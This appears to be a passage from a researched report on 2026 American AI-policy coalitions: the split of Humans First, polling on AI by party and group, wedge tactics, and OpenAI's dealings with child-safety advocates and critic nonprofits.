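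None of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, the subject that AI ethics scholars have studied longest. Nor do any mention copyright, data centers, China or whether states should keep the power to regulate AI. Allen told Nguyen that the participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the final text specifically addresses only weapons of mass destruction. An ethics scholar could fairly complain that the alliance united partly by leaving out the people whom AI already treats unfairly.

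The institute's poll doesn't show how well the agreement would hold up if people had to consider a real bill. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters who chose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty percent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people like the second option when it's worded that way, and the question didn't ask what people would give up for the first. The public may also care least about the organizers' main concern. The Seismic Foundation found, in research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that people ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships.

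Still, vague principles can be useful. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, helped draft the declaration and described it as a starting point for putting pressure on the government. Her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but they might worry more if churches and Republicans were asking for the same thing. Signing also demanded very little. Signers didn't have to share an office, a donor or a press officer, and those who disliked Bannon didn't have to defend him.

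### Humans First and the accusations against it

The founders of Humans First tried to unite left and right in a single organization. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group grew out of the Center for AI Safety, whose directors began discussing the idea with Allen in summer 2025. Two of the center's staff registered the group in California in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started. Allen doesn't share the safety movement's belief that AI could end humanity, but he thought its warnings were compelling enough to build a popular movement on.

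The group launched publicly in March with a conservative wing led by Amy Kremer and a progressive wing led by Alexander McCoy. Kremer had been an early organizer of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She had also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. McCoy, a former Marine, had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential run. In their main shared campaign, the two wings asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies and their largest investors.

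Close to 75 people came to a town hall that Humans First held in a Manhattan church one evening in March. Half an hour after it started, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking the group, which he called "a censorship power play". His post received more than 21 million views. Elon Musk shared it and called the essay "troubling," as NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports.

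In the essay, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that an organization funds or runs as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built the group to persuade conservatives to support regulation they would never have accepted from progressives in the San Francisco Bay Area. He pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received over $12 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder rooted in effective altruism whose money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

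Schachtel was right about where the group came from. One of its organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, confirmed to NBC that the center had incubated it and lent it money, and another organizer told Spitfire News about the incubation when asked. But Schachtel found no mention of the founders on the group's website, and an organization that campaigns against hidden influence should have made that information public.

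The money is harder to trace. Kremer told the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the center for several years. By August, however, the group had not repaid the center's loan, and Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how large it was. Humans First also did not answer a question about other funders. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

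Schachtel had much less evidence for his claims about motives. He called the group a "censorship vehicle" but cited no Humans First proposal to restrict political speech. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a stooge, and he had been attacking AI on a popular conservative show for years. A wealthy organization can start a group that real people then join, and the people who came to the church were real, so it would be wrong to call the whole group fake.

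### Incompatible members or outside attack

The alliance ended a month after the New York meeting, when Humans First announced that it would become a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own. There are two explanations for the split, and everyone who offers one has something to gain.

Kremer blames incompatible members. She told the Washington Examiner that uniting left and right was a great idea in theory, but that the two sides have different vocabularies and ways of working. She told Transformer that supporters have to trust a movement's leaders, and that her supporters would not trust people who disliked Trump.

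The New York audience leaned liberal, and almost everyone there raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them. But Humans First was also supporting a Florida bill that would have kept children from using AI companions without a parent's permission. Spitfire News pointed out that such a law would probably require age checks, and that the organizers largely avoided the subject that night. A conservative parent might accept those checks to protect children, while a progressive might worry that they would create a new database for the government to abuse.

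The other explanation for the split is the attack. Transformer concluded that the criticism seemed to have played a significant role, although it came mostly from posts on X and private conversations in Washington. Trump listened to critics such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, and he tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Kremer's whole plan was to persuade him, so an accusation that secret progressives ran her organization threatened that plan. McCoy had far less to lose, since a progressive organizer gains nothing from Trump's approval.

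The timing suggests that the attack was the immediate cause. Everyone involved knew in January that Kremer and McCoy disagreed about Trump, and they had designed the group with separate wings for that reason. Neither side has described a specific policy dispute that could explain why the arrangement failed in April. Kremer also has a motive to play down the attack, since admitting that Sacks drove out her allies would make her look weak.

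But Sacks's attack could only work because the two groups, as Kremer describes, needed to impress different people. Outside pressure probably caused the split by exploiting this existing weakness, which their shared organization made much worse. Kremer had to answer for McCoy's staff and donors, whereas Bannon and Weingarten, who both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, don't have to answer for each other's.

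In a follow-up for The Dossier, Schachtel offered a third explanation, that the same donors had simply replaced one brand with two. He argued that a genuine movement couldn't change its politics so quickly without its members revolting. He may be partly right, because Transformer also wrote that the new arrangement might work much like the old one. In late August, Ornstein emerged as a strategist for Irreplaceable, a new campaign to pause AI and put it under public control, while he was still working for the Center for AI Safety. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes the connection, but nobody has shown that Irreplaceable is the progressive half of Humans First under another name.

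Schachtel was wrong that nobody objected to the split. Allen left because of it. He had wanted a home for people who belong to neither party, though he admitted to Transformer that this might be "a pipe dream." McCoy helped with the split and then left too.

An organization that includes both left and right may still be possible. Humans in Control, which also began in January 2026, still describes itself as cross-partisan and wants an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. But the comparison is weak, because the group is much less prominent and has probably faced much less pressure.

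### What the conservative version achieved

Losing the progressives did not satisfy Kremer's critics. In May, Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the industry's main super PAC, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. Her group's opponents had gone from portraying it as a front for Silicon Valley liberals to portraying it as a right-wing mob, which suggests that they objected more to its demands than to its membership.

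The change did let Kremer speak to Trump's supporters as one of them. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* notes that even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. Trump later signed a pared-back order on overseeing AI models, which Kremer counted as a win. It's hard to know how much she influenced the order. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), sources familiar with the administration said nobody in her group had any influence in the White House.

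In October, Humans First published an "America First" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Visa restrictions appeal to Trump supporters who resent Silicon Valley's foreign workers, but many progressives would have refused to sign a platform that included such restrictions. The alliance's breakup therefore freed the conservatives to propose them, which could make the alliance harder to rebuild.

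### Protesters who ignored the split

Local protesters didn't divide as neatly as the national leaders. On July 18, three months after becoming a conservative group, Humans First held a national day of protest against data centers. The Illinois Green Party helped organize one event, and people at another carried signs against the federal immigration agency. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) treats this as proof that the group's conservatism is a lie. Townhall is partisan, but the article also makes a fairer point, citing a Fox News finding that few people attended several of the protests.

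Humans First had publicly invited local groups to sign up, and people on the left also oppose data centers. That is enough to explain the Greens' involvement without a hidden network. Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, defended their presence by saying that Trump's movement had grown by converting people from outside the party.

In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested against CoreWeave's planned data center. Some progressives had emailed one of the organizers, Renee Spaziani, to ask whether Humans First supported causes they hated. Spaziani, who sides with neither party, went ahead anyway. She learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a reporter on the day of the protest and replied that she was focused on the data center. Most of the others Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Democrats, Republicans and people fed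 up with both parties then set off for the site together, through wildfire smoke and rain heavy enough to flood the roads.

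## Which disagreements run deepest

A disagreement between two groups can run deep because they are hostile to each other or because one group's remedy would badly hurt the other, and these don't always go together. Safety researchers and ethics scholars have traded insults in public since 2023, but few of either group's proposals would harm the other. The electricians' union has nothing against nurses, but the moratorium that the nurses' union supports would stop much of the electricians' work.

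### Scoring the rifts

The table below scores hostility separately from conflict over remedies, because people who get along can still want incompatible remedies. How far a dispute concerns facts, interests, values or identity affects whether evidence or a payment could end it. The scores are judgments, and people on either side of each disagreement would dispute some of them.

| Rift | Hostility | Could evidence settle it? | Could a payment or compromise settle it? | Do the remedies exclude each other? |
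|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and ethics scholars | High | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Building trades and other workers | Moderate | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A halt and the race with China | Moderate but rising | Partly | Partly | Usually |
| Artists who would license their work and artists who refuse | Low | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
| Banning AI personhood and leaving the question open | Low | Partly | Yes, for now | Yes |
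| Left and right | High | No | Partly | Sometimes |

Evidence would do little to resolve the unions' disagreement, because both sides accept that data centers bring construction work. The Cornell labor scholar Arthur Wheaton told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain." A guarantee of other work could win over the electricians, but truck drivers would be harder to persuade because, according to Wheaton, unions want nothing to do with technology that replaces people. The unions' remedies are incompatible only when one union wants construction to stop.

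AI companies haven't disclosed what most licenses would pay, and artists would benefit from better evidence about the money. Letting each artist choose whether to take part is only a partial compromise, because one artist's license can hurt another. A songwriter who refuses still has to compete with a model trained on the songs of everyone who accepted.

Evidence about consciousness could change some minds about AI personhood, but not the minds of people who believe only God can make a person. Both sides might accept a law that keeps companies liable without addressing sentience, at least until many voters believe their AI companions can suffer. A legislature can't both rule out personhood and leave it open, but the losing side would give up very little today because hardly anyone is seeking rights for existing chatbots.

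No test result would make Amy Kremer's supporters trust people who dislike Trump. Left and right can work together despite this distrust by keeping separate organizations and making the same demand, as opponents of federal preemption did. But their remedies conflict once someone has to write the law and decide, for example, whether it covers discrimination or makes adults prove their age.

### Safety and ethics compared with a halt and a race

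The loudest quarrel among people who study AI's harms is between the safety and ethics camps, but their remedies may conflict less than those of people who want to halt advanced AI and people who want to beat China to it. One way to check is to imagine each group getting everything it asks for.

Hawks and people who want a halt disagree more deeply than ethics scholars and safety researchers do. Safety researchers would lose almost nothing if ethics scholars won disclosure of training data, a right to appeal automated decisions and strict limits on harmful uses. If safety advocates won an international halt to more powerful models, ethics scholars would still have to deal with today's hiring software and surveillance, but the halt wouldn't make either worse. An American halt, however, would threaten the lead that hawks care about most, and a race with few restrictions would give people who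 want a halt the outcome they fear.

Evidence could settle part of both disagreements. Researchers can test how capable AI has become, but safety researchers and ethics scholars would still have different priorities. Trials of inspection methods could show hawks whether a halt can be verified. But the most convincing evidence that nobody can control an AI system might arrive too late to help.

Compromise is also easier between safety and ethics. A legislature could require companies to test a model for both bias and deception, even if the two fields never agreed on which test matters more. A joint slowdown with China might satisfy hawks who only fear falling behind, but not those who want the United States to dominate.

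One objection to this comparison is that safety advocates and ethics scholars do compete for scarce things, such as grants or a place in a bill. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, for example, would have benefited safety advocates partly at ethics scholars' expense.

Disputes between other camps may also hurt ethics scholars. Merve Hickok leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Hickok argues that money for the opposing camps has polarized the field. Policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this split undermines policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her center nevertheless endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside the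 safety group Pause AI, according to the list published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

The disagreement over whether to race is also less absolute than it sounds. Many safety researchers don't want an immediate halt, and both hawks and safety advocates support chip controls. The dispute has nonetheless grown louder. Industry-backed super PACs accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress, and David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

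The claim about remedies holds up better against these objections than the claim about noise. A badly designed bargain can advance safety at the expense of ethics, or the reverse, but lawmakers can fix that with a better bargain. No law can require American companies both to halt AI development and to speed it up. A halt that included China would ease this conflict, but it would need China's agreement.

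### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The American public is less divided over AI than its leaders are, at least when pollsters ask about worries and safeguards. The table below draws on six polls with different sponsors. Anthropic (2026) paid YouGov for a very large survey of people aged 16 and over. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, sponsored the poll reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The other four are the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), an Economist survey by YouGov (2026), the poll in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

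| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI will displace jobs | 67% | 62% | Anthropic: 51,993 people, November to December 2025 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov: May to June 2026 |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% | Common Dreams: 2,257 likely voters, December 2025 |
| Government should be involved in AI development and regulation | 79% | 68% | Anthropic: same survey |
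| The costs of data centers outweigh the benefits | 76% | 62% | Marquette Law School Poll: 982 adults, April 2026 |
| It is extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center: 3,488 adults, June 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times: published October 2026 |

The parties agree most about jobs and the power of technology companies. They differ most over speed and leadership, the same subjects that divide supporters of a halt from hawks. But a majority of Republicans think the drawbacks of data centers outweigh the benefits, contrary to what their party's leaders have been saying.

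YouGov found a gap of 5 percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast, while AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 a few months later. Between the two polls, several AI company leaders called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one, so some Republicans may have followed the president. But the pollsters also used different samples and wording, and we can't tell from one comparison why the results differ. If later polls also find a wide gap, the halt will have become a partisan issue, and left and right will find it harder to campaign for it together.

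Many voters see caution and American leadership in AI as compatible. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet 43% of adults in Pew's survey thought American leadership extremely or very important. If both figures held for the same population, at least 23% of people would want both. This is a rough estimate, because the pollsters questioned different groups six months apart. Views on American leadership differ even more by age than by party, with 56% of people 65 and older rating it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

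### Extinction, jobs and relationships

Safety advocates put extinction first, but most of the public doesn't. The best evidence is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

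This experiment measured which messages people found compelling, but people can worry about a danger even if a slogan about it doesn't persuade them. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) and found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. People seem to worry about all three dangers to a similar degree when asked about them one at a time.

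AP-NORC similarly found that about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main worry was self-driving trucks on the interstate, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a think tank poll that asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or AI escaping human control. More of them chose economic disruption. In Anthropic's survey, people also feared criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue."

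A campaign that mentions only extinction will therefore probably reach fewer people than one that also mentions jobs and children. Most people don't seem to regard present harms and loss of control as rival causes, so the public isn't necessarily siding with ethics scholars against safety researchers. People may also care less about AI than these figures suggest, since respondents in Seismic's five countries ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

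### Churchgoers, union households and occupations

Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organization, found that 61% of the Protestant churchgoers it surveyed worried about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among evangelicals and 55% among the others (Kumar, 2026, *Over 60% of churchgoers worried about AI’s influence on Christianity, survey shows*). The survey covered only churchgoers, so it doesn't show whether religious people worry more than everyone else. Some believers also have mixed views. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that a meaningful share of Christians trust AI's spiritual guidance as much as a pastor's, while large majorities worry about it misreading scripture or replacing God.

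Good data on union members are scarcer. AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, released in May 2026, reports gaps of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. Union households saw AI at work almost equally as a matter of privacy and of freedom. The federation paid for the poll to promote its program, and these results don't show whether electricians and nurses disagree about data centers as their leaders do.

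The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports that 60% of 2,511 working-class registered voters polled wanted a pause on data center construction to study its effects. Working Families Power, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned the poll. The result suggests that the building trades' leaders hold a minority view among working-class voters, but many of those voters don't work in construction and would lose no wages during a pause.

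In Anthropic's survey, people in arts and design were the occupational group most worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, followed by educators. Fear of job loss rose with education and was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. It was lower among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among those who didn't use it at all (70%). Daily users may have learned what AI can't do, or may have jobs where it helps them. Either way, unions may find office workers harder to organize against AI as more of them use it.

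### Support for specific rules

The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll of likely voters also asked about specific rules, which the institute campaigns for itself.

- **Superintelligence:** 69% supported the institute's conditional ban, and 9% were opposed.
- **Liability:** 71% agreed that AI must not shield the people who deploy it from legal responsibility.
- **Honesty about being a machine:** 78% wanted AI to identify itself as artificial and not claim experiences it doesn't have. Someone who thinks a future AI could be conscious might agree with this, so it isn't a vote against personhood.

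University researchers have found similar support for milder rules. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (September 2026) found that 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much.

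Support for slowing AI down depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But when Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would best make AI benefit humanity, 27% included slowing development for safety, while 47% included making companies legally liable for harm. The institute wants a ban and Anthropic sells AI, so both sponsors have an interest in the answer. The results are compatible, because a person can support a pause but consider legal liability more important.

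Voters are much more divided over who should make the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A coalition that asks only for safety tests can appeal to nearly all these voters, but it risks losing some when it says whether Washington or the states should run the tests.

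## How wedge tactics split these groups

If the groups behind an AI law disagree about something else, an opponent may be able to stop the law by getting one of them to leave, without convincing voters that AI is safe. A wedge issue can do this by making the alliance more trouble than it is worth. Steve Bannon and Randi Weingarten could both sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration partly because it doesn't cover discrimination or data centers, so an opponent would want to ask them about both in public.

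### When wedges work

*The Persuadable Voter* (D. Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, 2008) examines this tactic in American presidential campaigns. Partisans who disagreed with their party about an issue important to them, such as Democrats who opposed abortion, were more likely than other partisans to vote for the other side, especially when the campaign drew their attention to the issue. A disagreement therefore has little effect unless the voter cares about it and hears about it. Campaigns raised divisive subjects more often in direct mail than in television advertisements, because a letter can reach wavering voters without annoying everyone else.

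Wedges often fail, though. In *Moral Issues and Voter Decision Making in the 2004 Presidential Election*, Hillygus and Shields (2005) found that once they accounted for voters' other opinions, views on gay marriage had no separate effect on how people voted in battleground states, or even in states with a ballot measure against gay marriage. Iraq, terrorism and the economy mattered much more. Many commentators had thought that the ballot measures helped George W. Bush win.

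The dispute over a moratorium on data center construction meets all the conditions for a wedge. The electricians' union disagrees with the nurses about it, the electricians' wages depend on the outcome, and AI companies make sure the electricians hear about it. The dispute over legal personhood for AI would make a poor wedge today, because it affects hardly anyone's life yet.

Opponents also have to consider whom they will need later. *Exploiting the Cracks*, by Marc van de Wardt, Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt (2014), examines how Western European parties used the issue of European integration, which divides many mainstream parties. Parties that had never governed were more willing to exploit the issue than those that regularly joined governing coalitions, which held back because they might need the other parties as partners after the next election. An AI company that needs electricians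 has a similar reason to avoid antagonizing their union, while a single-purpose super PAC has few such relationships to protect.

A laboratory experiment suggests that allies can protect themselves by talking to each other. In *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2007) had one participant play a leader who could take money from two others, or rob just one and give the other a share. The robbery failed only if both players paid to resist, so the player offered a share had good reason to do nothing. Leaders left both players alone 7% of the time when the two couldn't communicate, and 25% to 37% of the time when they could. But when leaders could read the messages, they used them to choose a victim.

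Allies who already think badly of each other are easier to split. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) describes one cause of this, the tendency to see opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. Its survey of people involved in land-use disputes around Lake Tahoe found that the distortion grew with the distance between two people's beliefs. On the industry's side, the heads of the super PAC network Leading the Future, which had $100 million behind it, described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment," as quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, although the safety advocates' own super PACs had less money at the time. People who see their opponents this way will probably also see an ally's compromise with them as betrayal.

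Public relations consultants have turned division into a method. In a 1991 speech to American cattle producers, the consultant Ronald Duchin sorted activists into four types:

- **Radicals** want to change the whole system, and a company can't satisfy them.
- **Idealists** want to do right, and may change their minds if someone shows them that their position hurts people.
- **Realists** accept trade-offs and will work within the system.
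- **Opportunists** want attention, influence or a job, and will settle for something that looks like a partial victory.

Duchin advised companies to isolate the radicals, educate the idealists into becoming realists, and make a deal with the realists. He expected the opportunists to go along with the deal. John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton made the strategy well known in *Toxic Sludge Is Good for You* (1995). Duchin was pitching it as a consultant and offered no test of whether it works. His categories also describe people as their opponents see them. A "realist" who makes a deal may have been outmaneuvered or may have got the best law available.

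### The cheapest departure

An opponent trying to split a coalition might ignore both the largest group and the one that would leave for the smallest offer. Suppose, for example, that a bill on AI needs 60 votes in a legislature, and five groups can each deliver some of them.

| Group | Votes it delivers | Price | Votes left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office unions | 24 | $30 million | 48 |
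| Building trades | 16 | $6 million | 56 |
| Parents' groups | 14 | $8 million | 58 |
| Artists | 10 | $3 million | 62 |
| Safety advocates | 8 | $20 million | 64 |

Together the groups have 72 votes, so they can lose 12 and still pass the bill. The artists would leave for the least money, but the bill would pass without them. The opponent's best option is to pay the building trades $6 million, far less than the $100 million that defeating the bill might be worth to a company.

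A wedge could be even cheaper, because the opponent would pay only for publicity. Suppose the opponent gets everyone arguing about whether the bill should also ban data center construction. If the office unions insist on the ban, the building trades will leave without being paid to.

The allies can make themselves harder to split by recruiting more votes than they need. If churches with 5 votes and a buyout price of $5 million joined, the total would be 77. Losing the building trades would then leave 61 votes, so the opponent would have to buy out the artists too, for $9 million altogether.

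Real groups don't disclose what concessions would get them to leave a coalition. When a union does leave, it rarely takes all its votes with it. One departure can also lead to others, since some groups join only because they expect the coalition to win.

### Side payments

The American Infrastructure Alliance, which joined OpenAI and other companies with five construction unions, resembles this example. The training money and the unions' promise to help with public policy are on record. Critics can infer that the companies wanted to separate these unions from the nurses and teachers, but the shortage of electricians also gives the companies an ordinary reason to be generous to them. Electricians would have opposed a construction ban anyway, so the money probably made their campaign louder without changing their position.

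A rule that favors one group can also divide it from the others, and President Trump may have meant his promise to spare state child-safety laws to do this. But he may just have agreed with the parents' groups or wanted parents' votes.

Not every gift is a side payment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for an international network of researchers who will develop tools for measuring AI's effects on children. Researchers need better tools, and there is no sign that any group dropped a demand in return. OpenAI's earlier agreement with the nonprofit Common Sense Media is more likely to have been a side payment, because the group's demands changed.

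### The separate deal on child safety

Common Sense Media rates films, games and apps for parents, and it campaigns for children's safety online. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill the group had sponsored on children's use of chatbots, so the group planned to put similar rules to the state's voters. That December OpenAI proposed a rival ballot measure that largely repeated existing law, including a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. Under both proposals, the measure with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. It put Common Sense in an awkward position because voters who saw two child-safety measures might easily have picked the weaker one.

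In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot measures. The joint measure would have made companies estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and keep chatbots from simulating romance with children. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that it also gave up families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general. Common Sense Media (2026) still called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country, and its founder, James Steyer, said he didn't want to confuse voters with competing proposals.

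Common Sense's old allies were furious. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that it had negotiated without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside it. His group and Tech Oversight California warned lawmakers that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could protect companies from liability for emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also reports that some advocates thought OpenAI backed the measure because it feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media. Bennett pointed to another possible motive: if voters approved the measure, changing it would take two-thirds of the legislature, so weak rules would be hard to strengthen.

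A more innocent explanation is that this was an ordinary compromise. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid an expensive campaign and get rules it could accept, while Common Sense got most of what it wanted from a state whose governor had just vetoed the rest. Steyer openly described his approach as strategic.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organizations to endorse its proposals without telling them that OpenAI was funding it. The San Francisco Standard described the group as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, and one nonprofit leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling." Futurism's *Open Secrets* reports that at least two organizations withdrew when they found out. This is close to astroturfing, since the endorsements of real charities made a company's campaign look like theirs.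 The coalition may have worried that OpenAI's name would distract from the proposals, but the charities would surely have wanted to know about the funding.

The split among the child-safety groups lasted only a few months. Common Sense met with the measure's opponents and the measure went on hold, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups called on OpenAI to withdraw it completely, saying that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides "does not get to write the rules." Later that month, in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), Common Sense backed a bill in the legislature.

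On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, a child-safety law named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). The law restores a limited right for families to sue for damages when a company breaks certain rules and a child suffers actual harm, but financial losses must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must be serious (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*). OpenAI (2026) had written to Newsom two weeks earlier that it "strongly supports" the bill.

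The groups that refused the deal got more on the right to sue than Common Sense had got alone. Still, the ballot measure may have helped those groups. Steyer said in January that he would prefer a law from the legislature, and the prospect of an OpenAI-backed constitutional amendment gave legislators a reason to hurry.

### Attacks on funding and motives

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected that he or other competitors were behind some of its critics.

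Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the safety nonprofit Encode, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy brought him a subpoena from OpenAI. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that the company wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*), received a similar demand. He denied taking money from Elon Musk and said that insurers had since refused to cover his organization because of the news coverage. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggested that another way to limit what organizations say would be "making them uninsurable."

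OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that the company was looking for conflicts of interest, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his explanation. OpenAI was also looking beyond small nonprofits. That August, a judge told it to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

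Kwon's explanation is a good reason to ask who funds Encode, but not to demand everything that Calvin wrote about a state bill. The nonprofits' suspicion of intimidation is reasonable, though they are inferring what OpenAI wanted. The subpoenas did not stop the bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that autumn. Their main effect was probably to take time and money from organizations with little of either.

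David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is an easier attack to make because it doesn't require evidence about a particular group. It suggests that wealthy donors manufactured the public's dislike of AI. Donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with existential risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But most of that money went toward persuading elite institutions, and it can hardly have produced the anger in towns that are fighting data centers over electricity bills. Sacks may sincerely believe that it did, and the devil shift, the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice, would explain why.

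Some industry figures have gone further and tried to tie the whole movement to violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is fair to ask people who predict extinction to speak carefully, but one reader's alleged crime doesn't show that the book encouraged it, and blaming "doomers" in general holds moderate groups responsible too. The accusation resembles Duchin's tactic of isolating radicals, though it may simply reflect anger at an attack on a colleague.

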